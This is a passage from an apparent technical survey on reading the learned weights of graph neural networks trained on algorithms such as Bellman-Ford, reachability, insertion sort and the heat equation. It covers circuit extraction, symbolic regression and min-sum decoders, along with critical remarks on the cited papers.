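For most tasks, plain weight size was a worse guide than the other three scores. It ranks the connections identically for all seven tasks, so it can't separate those needed for Prim's algorithm from those needed for breadth-first search. The weight gradient was the only score that failed to find the ten-connection circuit, but in this network it did surprisingly well, often beating both forms of attribution patching. No score was best in both networks, which is a reason to try several and compare them using ablations.

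At $K = 500$, each circuit contained less than 1% of the core's connections. He and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' circuits as the total absolute weight of the connections they share, divided by the total absolute weight of the connections in at least one of them. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, which all use edge lengths, overlapped substantially. So did the circuits for depth-first search and for finding articulation points and bridges, two tasks whose standard algorithms use depth-first search. He and colleagues suggest that such sharing may explain why training on related tasks together can improve performance on each.

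The overlap fits that explanation but is fairly weak evidence for it. Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford have the same correct answers, so a network could solve both tasks with one procedure unrelated to either algorithm. The corrupted inputs may also contribute to the overlap. He and colleagues removed the source marker, the edge lengths and the node positions (evenly spaced numbers that distinguish the nodes) from the inputs for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford. Connections that carry this information would score highly for all three tasks. The second group is harder to explain this way, because the corruption for depth-first search was the same as for breadth-first search. Deleting the circuit for one task and measuring the accuracy on another would test sharing more directly.

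### How the corrupted inputs affect the result

A connection can get a high attribution score only if it carries different values on the real and corrupted inputs. Suppose the corrupted graphs for shortest paths had kept their edge lengths and changed only the starting values. The two connections that read the lengths would then carry the same values in both runs and score 0. The first path would contain the eight connections from the starting value to the output. A circuit made of these alone would give every node near the source a distance of 0, so the sufficiency test would reveal the mistake.

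For articulation points and bridges, the correct answer depends only on the graph's edges. The corruption keeps every edge and removes the node positions, so the correct answer stays the same. Without the positions, a network that aggregates by maximum gives every node the same vector and can no longer find the answer. The scores therefore show which connections carry the positions, and these may differ from the connections that would respond to a change in the graph itself. He and colleagues mention changing the edges as an alternative.

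How researchers delete a connection also matters. He and colleagues run a circuit using only its own weights, which is the same as setting the others to zero. Hanna and colleagues replace the values outside the circuit with values from the corrupted run. They cite advice against using zeros, because a value that never normally occurs can break a network even when the deleted part is unimportant. The two methods should nearly agree in the Bellman-Ford network, where the other weights are already close to zero, but they could give different results in the denser seven-task network.

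Research on language models gives some reason to be cautious about circuits found this way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that attribution patching with integrated gradients finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts, and that an explanation can look faithful on the data used to find it but fail on other data. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that most search methods have no guarantees and that small changes to the input can make a circuit unfaithful.

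Ablation measures what the connections do on real graphs, because the ablated network runs with its ReLUs switching on and off as usual. A plot of weight products instead treats every ReLU as active.

However, ablation can hide a fault that a plot would show. The faulty message function $d_u + w_{uv} - \text{ReLU}(w_{uv} - 10)$ is wrong only on edges longer than 10. If no test graph has such an edge, the extra ReLU unit outputs 0 in both the real and the corrupted runs, so its connections get attribution scores of 0 and deleting them changes nothing. The remaining circuit would pass both ablation tests, and its weights would be those of an exact Bellman-Ford update, but the full network would still give wrong distances on graphs with longer edges. The plain weight score would do better here, because the extra unit's weights are as large as the others.

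## Networks whose weights reveal a different procedure

Some trained networks contain faults that no test graph exposes. For example, the network that He and colleagues trained jointly on shortest paths and reachability had a perfect reachability score, but one weight and one bias suggest that it would fail on graphs with longer edges.

### Reachability as a cut-off on distance

The standard algorithm for reachability is breadth-first search, which ignores edge lengths. The source starts with the value 1 and all other nodes with 0, and in each round a node switches to 1 if any of its neighbours has a 1. He and colleagues supplied these starting values as a second input, alongside the usual ones for Bellman-Ford (0 for the source and a placeholder of 1,000 for the other nodes). They also added a second output, a score that is positive if the network classifies the node as reachable. The network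 has two layers, so "reachable" here means reachable along at most two edges.

The second task adds 192 connections to the 18,240 of the plain Bellman-Ford network. Going by the sizes of the layers, 128 of these carry the new input into the first layer and 64 lead to the new output. The extracted circuit has only 11 connections. Shortest paths require ten, and the eleventh leads to the reachability output, which leaves none for the new input. The circuit computes the score from the distance alone:

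$$\text{score} = -0.2927\, h + 2.6463$$

Here $h$, the value of a hidden unit in the last update function, is the node's distance on the network's own scale. The score is positive if $h$ is below 2.6463/0.2927, or about 9.04. Circuits from four other random starts worked the same way.

Distance can correctly separate reached nodes from unreached ones, because after two rounds of Bellman-Ford an unreached node still holds 1,000 and a reached node holds less. If all edge lengths were whole numbers, a cut-off at a true distance of 999.5 would never make a mistake. But any cut-off between the longest real distance in the training graphs and 1,000 separates the two classes in those graphs, so a network could fit the training data without learning a safe one. In the fixed set of training paths, the longest distance is only 4 + 5 = 9.

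If the formula is right, the network should misclassify every reachable node for which $h$ is above 9.04. I infer this from the weights; He and colleagues report no such errors. They also don't give the weight that converts $h$ into the distance output, which is needed to express this cut-off as a true distance. If the L1 penalty had made the weights as small as an exact fit allows, that weight would be about 1.1 and the cut-off would be at a distance of about 10. With that cut-off, C in the four-node graph has a positive score, because its distance after two rounds is 5. If every edge were three times as long, C's distance would be 15 and its score about −1.3, so the network would classify it as unreachable, although breadth-first search gives the same answer for both graphs.

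The formula describes only the circuit, so the full network may not make exactly these errors. The circuit alone classified 98.31% of the test nodes correctly, so the remaining connections still changed the answer for almost 2% of them. If the cut-off causes the circuit's errors, the misclassified nodes should be the reachable ones farthest from the source, which would be easy to check.

The weight makes the score fall as the distance grows, but the position of the cut-off also depends on the bias, so the problem can't be found from the weight alone. With every weight unchanged, a bias of 1 would lower the cut-off to 3.4 and a bias of 100 would raise it to 342. Without a bias, the score could never be positive. The bias is a working part of the procedure here, whereas when a network computes distances, a bias is an error unless another bias cancels it.

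The bias also explains why the network still classified 81.98% of the nodes correctly after the ablation removed the circuit, even though its relative error on distances rose to 58,038. MINAR deletes connections but leaves biases in place, so every node gets a score of about 2.6463 and counts as reachable. This is correct for exactly the 81.98% of test nodes that are reachable.

The L1 penalty probably encourages this shortcut. A separate search would need its own chain of eight connections through the two layers, each of which adds to the penalty, while the shortcut needs only one connection and one bias. The search would also need a maximum to check whether any neighbour holds a 1, but the network aggregates with a minimum. Training the same network without the penalty would show how much the penalty matters.

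Veličković and colleagues had trained a network on the two tasks together in 2019 and found that this helped with shortest paths. On graphs of 20 nodes, the share of correct predecessors, averaged over all steps, was 97.13% with the reachability task and 82.40% without it. They suggested that the algorithms share subroutines, since both go through the neighbours of each node. The circuit that He and colleagues found shares work more crudely, with one answer as a by-product of the other, and doesn't explain the earlier gain in shortest paths. A fixed cut-off would also have worked badly in the 2019 experiment, because the placeholder was the longest shortest path in each graph plus 1. An unreached node in a small graph could therefore hold a value that was a real distance in a larger one. Varying the placeholder like this would probably have exposed or prevented the shortcut.

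### A minimum made of ReLU units

The network that He and colleagues trained without zero-length links had to learn to compare the best estimate from a node's neighbours, $x_{\text{nbr}}$, with the node's own estimate, $x_{\text{self}}$, a step the architecture usually supplies. It computes the smaller of the two as $x_{\text{nbr}} - \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}})$.

Two hidden units in the first layer's update function matter here. One computes $\text{ReLU}(0.4921\, x_{\text{nbr}})$, a scaled copy of the neighbours' value. The other computes $\text{ReLU}(0.5905\, x_{\text{nbr}} - 0.6102\, x_{\text{self}})$, which the network multiplies by a weight of 0.9620 to get a correction. The correction is on the network's own scale, so one has to divide it by 0.9620 · 0.5905 = 0.5681 before subtracting it from $x_{\text{nbr}}$.

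The table shows the first round for nodes A and S on the four-node graph, again with 100 as the placeholder. The last row is a made-up case in which both numbers are real distances.

| | $x_{\text{nbr}}$ | $x_{\text{self}}$ | Scaled copy | Comparing unit | Correction | Result | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | 4 | 100 | 1.97 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Node S | 101 | 0 | 49.70 | 59.64 | 57.37 | 0 | 0 |
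| Made-up case | 5 | 3 | 2.46 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 3.10 | 3 |

For A, the comparing unit receives 2.36 − 61.02, which is negative, so it makes no correction and A keeps the neighbours' offer. For S, the correction removes the whole offer of 101 and restores the source's 0. The last row shows the effect of the 3% gap between 0.5905 and 0.6102. The learned function is actually $\min(x_{\text{nbr}},\, 1.033\, x_{\text{self}})$.

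According to He and colleagues, the network can subtract the correction as late as the last update function, after the second layer has taken its minimum. In the second round, the candidate distance A receives from S would then be 101 + 4 = 105 instead of 0 + 4 = 4. This doesn't change the result, because A already has the distance 4 from the first round. The same is true in general, since any candidate based on a neighbour's old estimate was already available one round earlier. Such a network passes different intermediate values between nodes than Bellman-Ford does, but it ends with the same distances.

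The circuit for this network has 17 of the 18,240 connections, seven more than the circuit for the network with zero-length links. The circuit's relative test error was 0.0599, compared with 0.0642 for the full network. At epoch 10,000, a working circuit still needed 20 connections. The three that disappeared late in training ran to and from another hidden unit that did part of the same comparison.

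### How much of Bellman-Ford the architecture supplies

When the zero-length links are present, the designer supplies the minimum operation, the restriction to neighbours, the number of rounds and the starting values, and training only has to find a weighted sum.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, argued that this is why such networks work on graphs unlike those in training. They first trained plain ReLU networks on curved functions, such as squares and cosines. Outside the training range, the predictions soon became nearly linear along any direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in infinitely small steps. A ReLU network can therefore continue a linear function beyond its training data if the data cover enough directions, but it gets most other functions wrong there.

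The weighted sum in Bellman-Ford is linear, but a network that aggregates by sum would also have to learn the minimum, and its version would fail outside the training range. In experiments on shortest paths, Xu and colleagues found that building in the minimum helped much more on unfamiliar graphs than on familiar ones. They also note that choosing the right operation to build in takes knowledge of the problem or a long search.

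A sceptic can conclude that there is little left to discover, because anyone who chooses the minimum, the links and the number of layers has already written most of Bellman-Ford. In the simplest layer, only two effective weights and a combined bias remain to be learned. Reading them is more like checking that their values are right than discovering an unknown procedure.

For the main Bellman-Ford network this seems right, but having so few open choices also makes the test exact. Each remaining quantity has a known correct value, so a reader can measure an error of 3%, and Nerem and colleagues can derive a guarantee for every graph from a low training loss. If a network also had to learn which neighbours to consider and how to combine them, nobody would know in advance which of its numbers to compare with which correct values.

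The architecture does not determine the outcome either, since the same designs gave much larger test errors without the sparsity penalty. Xu and colleagues found that even networks with minimum aggregation did worse on unfamiliar graphs if the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. Where the designer left something open, reading the weights revealed two procedures that nobody had built in, the cut-off on distance and the comparison made of ReLU units.

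Saldyt and Kambhampati studied graph attention networks, which have less of the algorithm built in. Each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors, using attention weights that the network learns how to set. The network can learn to imitate a minimum by putting almost all the weight on one neighbour. In the standard version, edge lengths affect only the attention weights and the final output stage, so there is no natural place to add up distances along a path. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that trained networks either pass length information indirectly through the attention weights or leave the output stage to handle the lengths.

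Without training on intermediate steps, these networks scored 98.74% on breadth-first search and 90.14% on Bellman-Ford. Saldyt and Kambhampati compared trained networks with versions whose weights they had set directly from the algorithm. The attention patterns were slightly similar in the first steps and then diverged. Across networks, accuracy was not strongly related to how well the attention patterns or the predicted intermediate results matched the algorithm. This evidence comes from values computed while the networks ran, not from their weights. It shows that the networks did not follow the algorithm's steps, but it doesn't establish what they did instead.

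### A shortcut in learned insertion sort

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found a similar mismatch in a network trained to sort numbers. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and swaps each with its left neighbour until the number on its left is no larger. They trained the standard network from the CLRS-30 benchmark on insertion sort. The network treats each number as a node and connects every node to every other. The training loss has one part for the final order and another for the algorithm's intermediate states.

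Over 1,000 training steps, the loss for the final order fell quickly, while the loss for the intermediate states hardly changed. To see when the answer became available, Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the output stage, which normally runs only at the end, after every processing step. In a test on 64 sequences of 16 numbers, the decoded output was fully sorted for 5 sequences at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. True insertion sort finished 5 of the sequences at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output".

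The evidence comes from the network's activations (the values of its units while it runs) and its losses. Nobody read the weights, and the network's procedure remains unknown. A fully connected graph does allow a quick procedure. A single round of maximum aggregation over all nodes could find the number that comes just before a given number in sorted order, because it is the largest of the smaller numbers. The output stage may also do some of the sorting. Saldyt and Kambhampati found "a surprising amount of computation" in the output stages of their networks, and decoding early can't separate that work from the work of the layers before it. Training may also have been too short, since Saldyt and Kambhampati trained their networks for 10,000 steps.

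Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that can hardly avoid insertion sort. It connects only adjacent positions, so a number can move at most one place per step. In a sequence of 16, a number that starts last and belongs first needs 15 steps, which prevents the network from finishing early. Each node has one of six states, such as "the number now being inserted", and after every step the network reduces the node's vector to a four-bit code for its state. The designers also supply the result of every comparison between adjacent numbers. The network has to learn when to swap and how the states change.

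One decision requires information from the whole sequence, because the next insertion can start only when the current one has finished. An extra node collects information from all the edges and sends it to every position. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the network with and without a loss term that tells this node whether the insertion has finished:

| | Length 16 | Length 64 | Length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
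| With the extra loss term | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of sequences sorted correctly, and all training sequences had length 16. The successful network also matched the algorithm's state at every node, so it followed insertion sort step by step. This evidence is behavioural, even though it includes the intermediate steps, and doesn't guarantee success at every length. The extra node takes a weighted average over all the edges, counted once in each direction, which number 30 at length 16 and 254 at length 128. On a long enough sequence, the one comparison that matters could get too little weight.

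Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed only the extra loss term, so their results don't show whether the chain or the four-bit states alone would have stopped the shortcut. The zeros in the table show that training can fail to find the small remaining part of an algorithm even when the architecture supplies nearly all of it and the network has all the necessary information.

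## Fitting formulas to the message and update functions

A message function with three hidden layers of 300 units has 27 million routes from each input to each output. Nobody can read the product of the weights along every route, and removing connections only helps if few of them matter. Researchers can instead set the weights aside and use symbolic regression. They feed inputs to the trained message function, record the outputs, and have a program search for a short formula that reproduces them. They then do the same for the update function.

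### From recorded outputs to a formula

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, developed the method to find laws of physics. They trained graph neural networks to predict the accelerations of four or eight interacting particles. Each particle is a node, an edge connects every pair, and each node sums the messages it receives. In Newtonian mechanics, the forces on a particle also add up, and dividing the total by its mass gives its acceleration. The message function could therefore learn the force, and the update function the division.

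The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network in a way that leaves only a few message entries carrying information.
2. Run it on sample data and record the inputs and outputs of each learned function.
3. Search for formulas with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes and recombines candidates and keeps the short and accurate ones.
4. Choose one formula from the resulting list, which holds the best candidate of each length.
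5. Put the chosen formulas in place of the learned functions and refit their constants to the original data.

Fitting the message and update functions separately makes the search much smaller. If each could be any of a billion formulas, a search for the whole expression would have to cover $10^{18}$ combinations, while two separate searches would cover only two billion formulas in total.

Step 4 selects the formula that reduces the logarithm of the error most per added symbol. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) gives an example in which the best formulas with 16, 18 and 20 symbols had errors of 0.0260, 0.0128 and 0.0125. Going from 16 to 18 symbols halves the error and going from 18 to 20 hardly changes it, so the rule selects the formula with 18.

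Step 1 is necessary because a network with 100 message entries can spread a two-component force over all of them. Cranmer and colleagues compared such a network with one that had only two entries and with two 100-entry networks trained with penalties. One had an L1 penalty on its messages, not its weights. The other had a KL penalty, which pulls each entry towards random noise unless it carries useful information. For each network, they took the two entries that varied most (or, under the KL penalty, departed most from noise) and fitted each with a weighted sum of the true force components. The table shows how much of the variation these sums explained ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

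| Force, in two dimensions | 100 entries | 2 entries | 100 entries, L1 | 100 entries, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Proportional to $1/r$ | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| Proportional to $1/r^2$ | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |

The first three networks had almost equal test losses on the springs (0.047, 0.046 and 0.045), so prediction error would not have revealed this difference.

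Cranmer and colleagues also sketch a proof that the entries of narrow messages must be weighted sums of the force components if the network predicts perfectly. The update function turns one neighbour's message into a force, and the sum of several neighbours' messages into the sum of their forces. Applying it to a sum of messages gives the same result as applying it to each message and adding, so it is linear in the message. If the message has as many entries as the force, one can invert this linear function, so the message is the force multiplied by a matrix.

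For the springs, the search returned a message entry of roughly $(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and $r$ is the distance between them. The true force has components proportional to $\Delta x\,(1 - 1/r)$ and $\Delta y\,(1 - 1/r)$, so the entry is proportional to the force's component along a slanted direction.

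### Recovering a scheme for the heat equation

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2025), in *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks*, applied the method to a case where the answer is a known numerical algorithm. The heat equation describes how temperature spreads through a material. The finite volume method solves it approximately by dividing the material into cells, giving each cell one temperature and calculating how much heat crosses each shared face. In a time step $\Delta t$, the temperature of cell $P$ becomes

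$$T_P^{\text{new}} = T_P + \frac{\Delta t}{V_P} \sum_{N} \alpha \frac{A_{PN}}{\delta_{PN}} (T_N - T_P) + \Delta t\, S_P$$

where the sum runs over the neighbouring cells $N$. Here $V_P$ is the cell's size, $A_{PN}$ the size of the shared face, $\delta_{PN}$ the distance between the cells' centres, $\alpha$ the rate at which the material conducts heat and $S_P$ any heating from a source. This is a graph neural network layer with a sum as its aggregation.

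Each training graph had only two cells, both equilateral triangles with sides of length 2. Temperatures and sources were random, except in a few fixed cases such as two equal temperatures. The correct answers were computed with the scheme. For these triangles $A/(V\delta) = 1$, so the scheme reduces to $T_P + \alpha\,\Delta t\,(T_N - T_P) + \Delta t\, S_P$.

In a first experiment, the message function received the term $\alpha (A/\delta)(T_N - T_P)$ already computed, so the network only had to do the addition. Garnier and colleagues trained it on 100 two-cell graphs and tested it on 100 meshes of about 300 cells. Networks with and without an L1 penalty both fitted the training graphs, but only the penalised network stayed accurate on the meshes and over 50 time steps, much as in the shortest-path experiments. Garnier and colleagues report the errors only as plots.

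The paper also gives error bounds. For deep networks with an L0 penalty and a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, the error on any mesh is below $2\epsilon(1 + 2/\Delta t)$, which is $402\epsilon$ for a time step of 0.01. (The main text asks for a total loss smaller than the price of one non-zero parameter, which no working network can achieve. The appendix has the right condition.)

A second bound, for a one-layer network without a penalty, does not account for the biases. Summing the messages adds the message function's bias once per neighbour, and every cell in the training graphs has exactly one neighbour. Suppose this bias adds 0.1 to the new temperature for each neighbour and the update function's bias subtracts 0.1. With a fixed time step, the network's predictions are exact on every training graph, but the predicted temperature is 0.2 too high in a triangle with three neighbours.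 The penalty removes this problem by pushing both biases to zero.

Garnier and colleagues fitted formulas in a harder experiment. The message function now received $T_N$, $T_P$, $A$ and $\delta$ separately, and the update function received $T_P$, $S_P$, $\Delta t$, $V_P$ and the combined message $\bar m_P$. Both functions had three hidden layers of width 128, with units that can multiply their inputs. The search used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and it returned

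$$M = c_1 \frac{A_{PN}}{\delta_{PN}} (T_N - T_P), \qquad U = T_P + \frac{\Delta t}{V_P}\, \bar m_P + \Delta t\, S_P$$

Substituting $M$ into $U$ gives the finite volume scheme, with the constant $c_1$ in the place of $\alpha$.

The training data, as the paper describes them, can't fully explain this result. Garnier and colleagues write that they used the same two-cell graphs, in which $A/\delta$ is always $\sqrt{3}$. The formula $c\,(T_N - T_P)$ would fit those graphs equally well, and the search should rank it higher because it is shorter. Either the geometry varied in this experiment, or the factor $A/\delta$ reflects something other than what the network learned from the data. The same applies to $V_P$.

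They also trained a version without labelled answers. Its loss measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the heat equation:

$$\left| \frac{T^{\text{new}} - T}{\Delta t} - S - \alpha \nabla^2 T^{\text{new}} \right|$$

The term $\nabla^2 T$ compares the temperature at a point with the temperatures around it. Garnier and colleagues report that the search found the same scheme again. But the printed loss uses the new temperatures in this term, whereas the scheme uses the old ones. For two cells without sources, the loss is zero when the coefficient of $T_N - T_P$ is $\alpha\Delta t/(1 + 2\alpha\Delta t)$ instead of $\alpha\Delta t$. If $\alpha\Delta t$ is 0.01, the coefficient is 0.0098, and a fitted constant can easily make up the difference. Calculating $\nabla^2 T$ on a mesh also requires choosing a formula. If it is the finite volume formula, the loss already contains the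 term that the network is supposed to discover.

With the same kind of loss, Garnier and colleagues looked for more accurate schemes on 100 meshes of 100 to 600 cells. A two-layer network produced formulas close to the midpoint method, which estimates the temperatures halfway through the time step and then uses them to calculate the heat flow. The printed formula adds the whole source term in the half step, whereas the midpoint method adds half of it. A one-layer network with access to cells two steps away produced the original scheme plus a term $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(T_Q - T_P)$ for each such cell $Q$.

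The second formula can't be right as printed. On a grid of unit squares where the temperature is $x^2$, the four direct neighbours of a cell at $x = 0$ contribute 2 to the sum, which is the correct value of $\nabla^2 T$. The eight cells two steps away add 6, so the cell would warm four times too fast if $\Delta t/V_P$ multiplies both sums. Since Garnier and colleagues measured errors similar to those of a standard second-order method over a range of time steps, the printed formula is probably missing a factor or a sign.

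### Networks that imitate belief propagation

Belief propagation is an algorithm for estimating uncertain quantities that depend on each other, such as the temperatures of adjoining rooms. Each quantity is a node with its own evidence, and edges connect quantities that directly affect each other. In every round, each node sends each neighbour a message describing what the sender's evidence and the messages from its other neighbours imply about the recipient. The sender leaves out the recipient's message so that the recipient's evidence isn't counted twice. Each node then estimates its quantity by combining its evidence with the incoming messages. These estimates become exact on graphs without loops and are usually approximate otherwise. Many decoders for error-correcting codes use belief propagation.

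Li, Tolias and Pitkow (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Structure of Complex Systems Using Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks to reproduce the estimates of belief propagation over time. They used 36 systems of 12 to 18 quantities with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Each quantity $i$ has a precision $A_{ii}$, and each pair has a coupling strength $A_{ij}$. The evidence $b_i$ changed from time to time, and the network had to output the estimated mean of every quantity. All systems shared one message function and one update function, but each node and each edge had two learned numbers of its own.

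The best network matched the estimates on held-out data with an $R^2$ of 0.988. A network without edges reached 0.923, so the score is a fairly weak measure of how well the network learned the interactions.

Li and colleagues interpreted three parts of the trained network:

- The node vectors and messages had 12 entries each, but their variation was equivalent to only 1.74 and 3.37 independent directions. For any one node or edge, they lay close to a curve, so a single number could stand for the position on it.
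- Heat maps of these single numbers, drawn for one example node and edge, showed that a message depended mostly on the sender's state. The update function raised a node's state when the evidence was large and the combined message was small.
- The learned numbers for nodes and edges corresponded to the true precisions and couplings. A small separate network, trained on other systems to translate between them, recovered the precisions of two held-out systems with an $R^2$ of 0.946 and the couplings with 0.867.

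The correspondence in the last item depended on an L2 penalty on the learned numbers. Without the penalty, another network fitted the estimates just as well (0.989), but its numbers showed no simple structure.

These findings are consistent with belief propagation but don't single it out. The exact means satisfy $A_{ii}\mu_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\mu_j = b_i$, and one can often find them by repeatedly setting

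$$\mu_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{A_{ii}} \Big( b_i - \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\, \mu_j \Big)$$

This is Jacobi's method for linear equations. As in belief propagation, its messages depend on the sender's state and the coupling, and its update compares the evidence with the combined message, but it doesn't leave out what the recipient sent. The two methods' estimates change differently on the way to the answer, and the network accurately followed those of belief propagation as they changed. This is evidence for belief propagation, but Li and colleagues didn't test Jacobi's method. Their network also stores one vector per node, whereas belief propagation keeps a separate message for each direction of every edge. The heat maps are too coarse to show whether the network subtracts the recipient's contribution, but a formula for the message function could have shown this.

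### Formula fitting in 2026

SymTorch is a software package that automates most of the procedure. It records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part of a network and passes them to PySR, the search program that Garnier and colleagues also used. It can then insert the chosen formula into the network and continue training the rest. Tan and colleagues used it to repeat the particle experiments with four forces in two dimensions. For each network they fitted two message entries per force, eight in all:

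| Network | Entries with a formula of the correct form |
|---|---|
| 100 entries | 4 of 8 |
| 2 entries | 8 of 8 |
| 100 entries, L1 penalty | 6 of 8 |
| 100 entries, KL penalty | 4 of 8 |
| Pruned from 100 entries | 8 of 8 |

The count is generous because it includes formulas with an extra constant or only one of the two directions. Pruning switches off the message entries that vary least during training. Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to avoid setting the number of dimensions in advance, but as they describe it, pruning stops when exactly that many entries remain.

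In chemistry and materials science, there is often no known formula to recover. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) used a program to choose the layers and aggregations and train the network. The program then fitted formulas to each layer, leaving the aggregations unchanged. For predicting how strongly molecules bind to metal surfaces, the most accurate set of formulas had 1,912 coefficients and a typical error of 0.23 electronvolts. A sparsity penalty reduced this to 801 coefficients but raised the error to 0.27. For a property of a solar-cell material, reducing the number of coefficients from 397 to 304 raised the error from 0.0027 to 0.0049. Yao and colleagues prune such formulas further before interpreting them. Replacing weights with formulas doesn't by itself make a network readable, and 801 coefficients are much harder to follow than the ten weights of the Bellman-Ford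 circuit.

### Coordinates, sampled inputs and building blocks

A fitted message formula can look wrong even if the network is right, because the update function can undo many changes to the message. If the network sums its messages, each message can be the true force multiplied by any invertible matrix, which may depend on the receiving particle. This is why the receiver's mass was missing from some of the formulas that Tan and colleagues found. The messages could represent accelerations, which are the forces divided by that mass. In another experiment, they fitted formulas to a network trained on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. The fitted equations did not resemble Lorenz's, but after a linear change of coordinates their solutions traced the same two-lobed shape.

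Minimum aggregation allows any increasing function of each message entry, because the smallest candidate stays the smallest, but it doesn't allow arbitrary mixing of entries. For example, a message function could compute $(d_u + w_{uv})^2$ if the update function takes the square root. Substituting the message formula into the update formula cancels such transformations, so the result can be compared with the algorithm. Multiplying weights along a route cancels the rescaling of neurons in the same way, but it is exact, whereas each fitted formula adds its own error.

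Formula fitting can miss faults that appear only outside the range of the recorded inputs. If every recorded edge has length 10 or less, the search will return $d_u + w_{uv}$ with no error for the faulty message function $d_u + w_{uv} - \text{ReLU}(w_{uv} - 10)$. Someone who reads the weights would see the extra unit. Formula fitting still has an advantage over testing whole graphs here, because one can feed a length of 1,000 directly to the message function. This is harder in later layers, where the inputs are hidden vectors and it isn't obvious which ones can occur.

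Outside the training range, a fitted formula may match the real data better than it matches the network. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict the density around clumps of dark matter, leaving out the densest 20% of the data. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the omitted data, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula's smaller error on the omitted data is good for an astronomer who wants a law, but the gap between the two errors means that the formula and the network differ there by at least 0.05 on average. The formula is therefore a poor account of what the network computes on those data.

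Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks continue in nearly straight lines beyond their training data, so some disagreement with a fitted law such as $1/r^2$ is unavoidable there. Bellman-Ford is a more favourable case because ReLU units can compute its sums and minimums exactly. A fitted formula could then match the network on all inputs, but proving that it does requires examining the weights.

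The choice of operations and inputs also favours the expected formula. Garnier and colleagues allowed only the four operations that the finite volume scheme uses. Tan and colleagues supplied the distance $r$ as an input, with the simulation's added constant of 0.01 already included. Such choices make the expected formula short, and the search favours short formulas. They can't make a wrong formula fit, however, so a formula's error on new inputs, compared with that of rival formulas, is better evidence than its resemblance to the expected one. Leaving out an operation can also hide a fault. For instance, without a maximum or an if-then operation, the search could only approximate the bend at length 10.

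Reading the weights requires no such list, because they specify the function completely. The reader still has to recognise what the function does, and a formula can make that easier. The reachability shortcut that He and colleagues found in the weights is a straight line in one hidden value, so a search given that value and the score would have found a formula for it only a few symbols long.

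## Weights of networks built for practical use

Bellman-Ford already gives exact answers, so training can at best rediscover it. Engineers more often start with a known but imperfect algorithm and train a network to improve on it. The learned weights should then differ from the algorithm's, and the aim of reading them is to find out where and why. Decoders for error-correcting codes are the easiest of these networks to read because each weight belongs to one edge of a known graph.

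### Min-sum decoding with a weight on every message

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. The code BCH(63,36), for example, turns 36 message bits into 63 transmitted bits. These satisfy 27 parity checks, each requiring a particular group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. In the decoder's graph, every bit and check is a node, and edges connect each check to the bits in its group.

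The received signal gives the decoder a number $l_v$ for each bit $v$. It is positive if the bit is probably 0 and negative if it is probably 1, and its size measures the confidence. Min-sum decoding, a cheap approximation of belief propagation, refines these numbers by repeating two steps:

$$\mu_{v\to c} = l_v + \sum_{c' \neq c} \mu_{c'\to v}, \qquad \mu_{c\to v} = w_{c\to v} \Big(\prod_{v' \neq v} \text{sign}(\mu_{v'\to c})\Big) \min_{v' \neq v} |\mu_{v'\to c}|$$

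In each round, each bit $v$ first adds its own evidence $l_v$ to the messages from all its checks except $c$, and sends the sum to $c$. Each check then sends $v$ a message favouring the value that would give the group an even number of 1s, with the confidence of the least certain other bit. If the other two bits in a group of three send 3 and −1, they are probably 0 and 1, so the third bit should be 1 and the check sends it −1. After the last round, the sign of $l_v$ plus all incoming messages decides the bit.

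In the classical algorithm every $w$ is 1. *Deep Learning Methods for Improved Decoding of Linear Codes* (Nachmani, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) trained a separate weight for every edge and round, so any value other than 1 departs from the classical algorithm.

These weights can be read one at a time because the weights on $l_v$ are fixed at 1, which sets the scale. If the decoder could also scale $l_v$, it could double every number in one round and halve the next round's weights, much as two Bellman-Ford layers can use different units of distance. Nachmani and colleagues fixed the weights on $l_v$ because training them brought no improvement.

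### Two reasons to shrink a message

According to Nachmani and colleagues, the weights correct for both the min-sum approximation and cycles in the graph. In small examples, either one alone can push a weight below 1.

The min-sum approximation overstates a check's confidence. If two other bits both send 1, the check sends 0.43 under belief propagation, and if five other bits send 1, it sends 0.04. Under min-sum it sends 1 in both cases, so the correct weights are 0.43 and 0.04. Stronger evidence needs less correction, so if two bits both send 10, belief propagation gives 9.3, min-sum gives 10, and the correct weight is 0.93.

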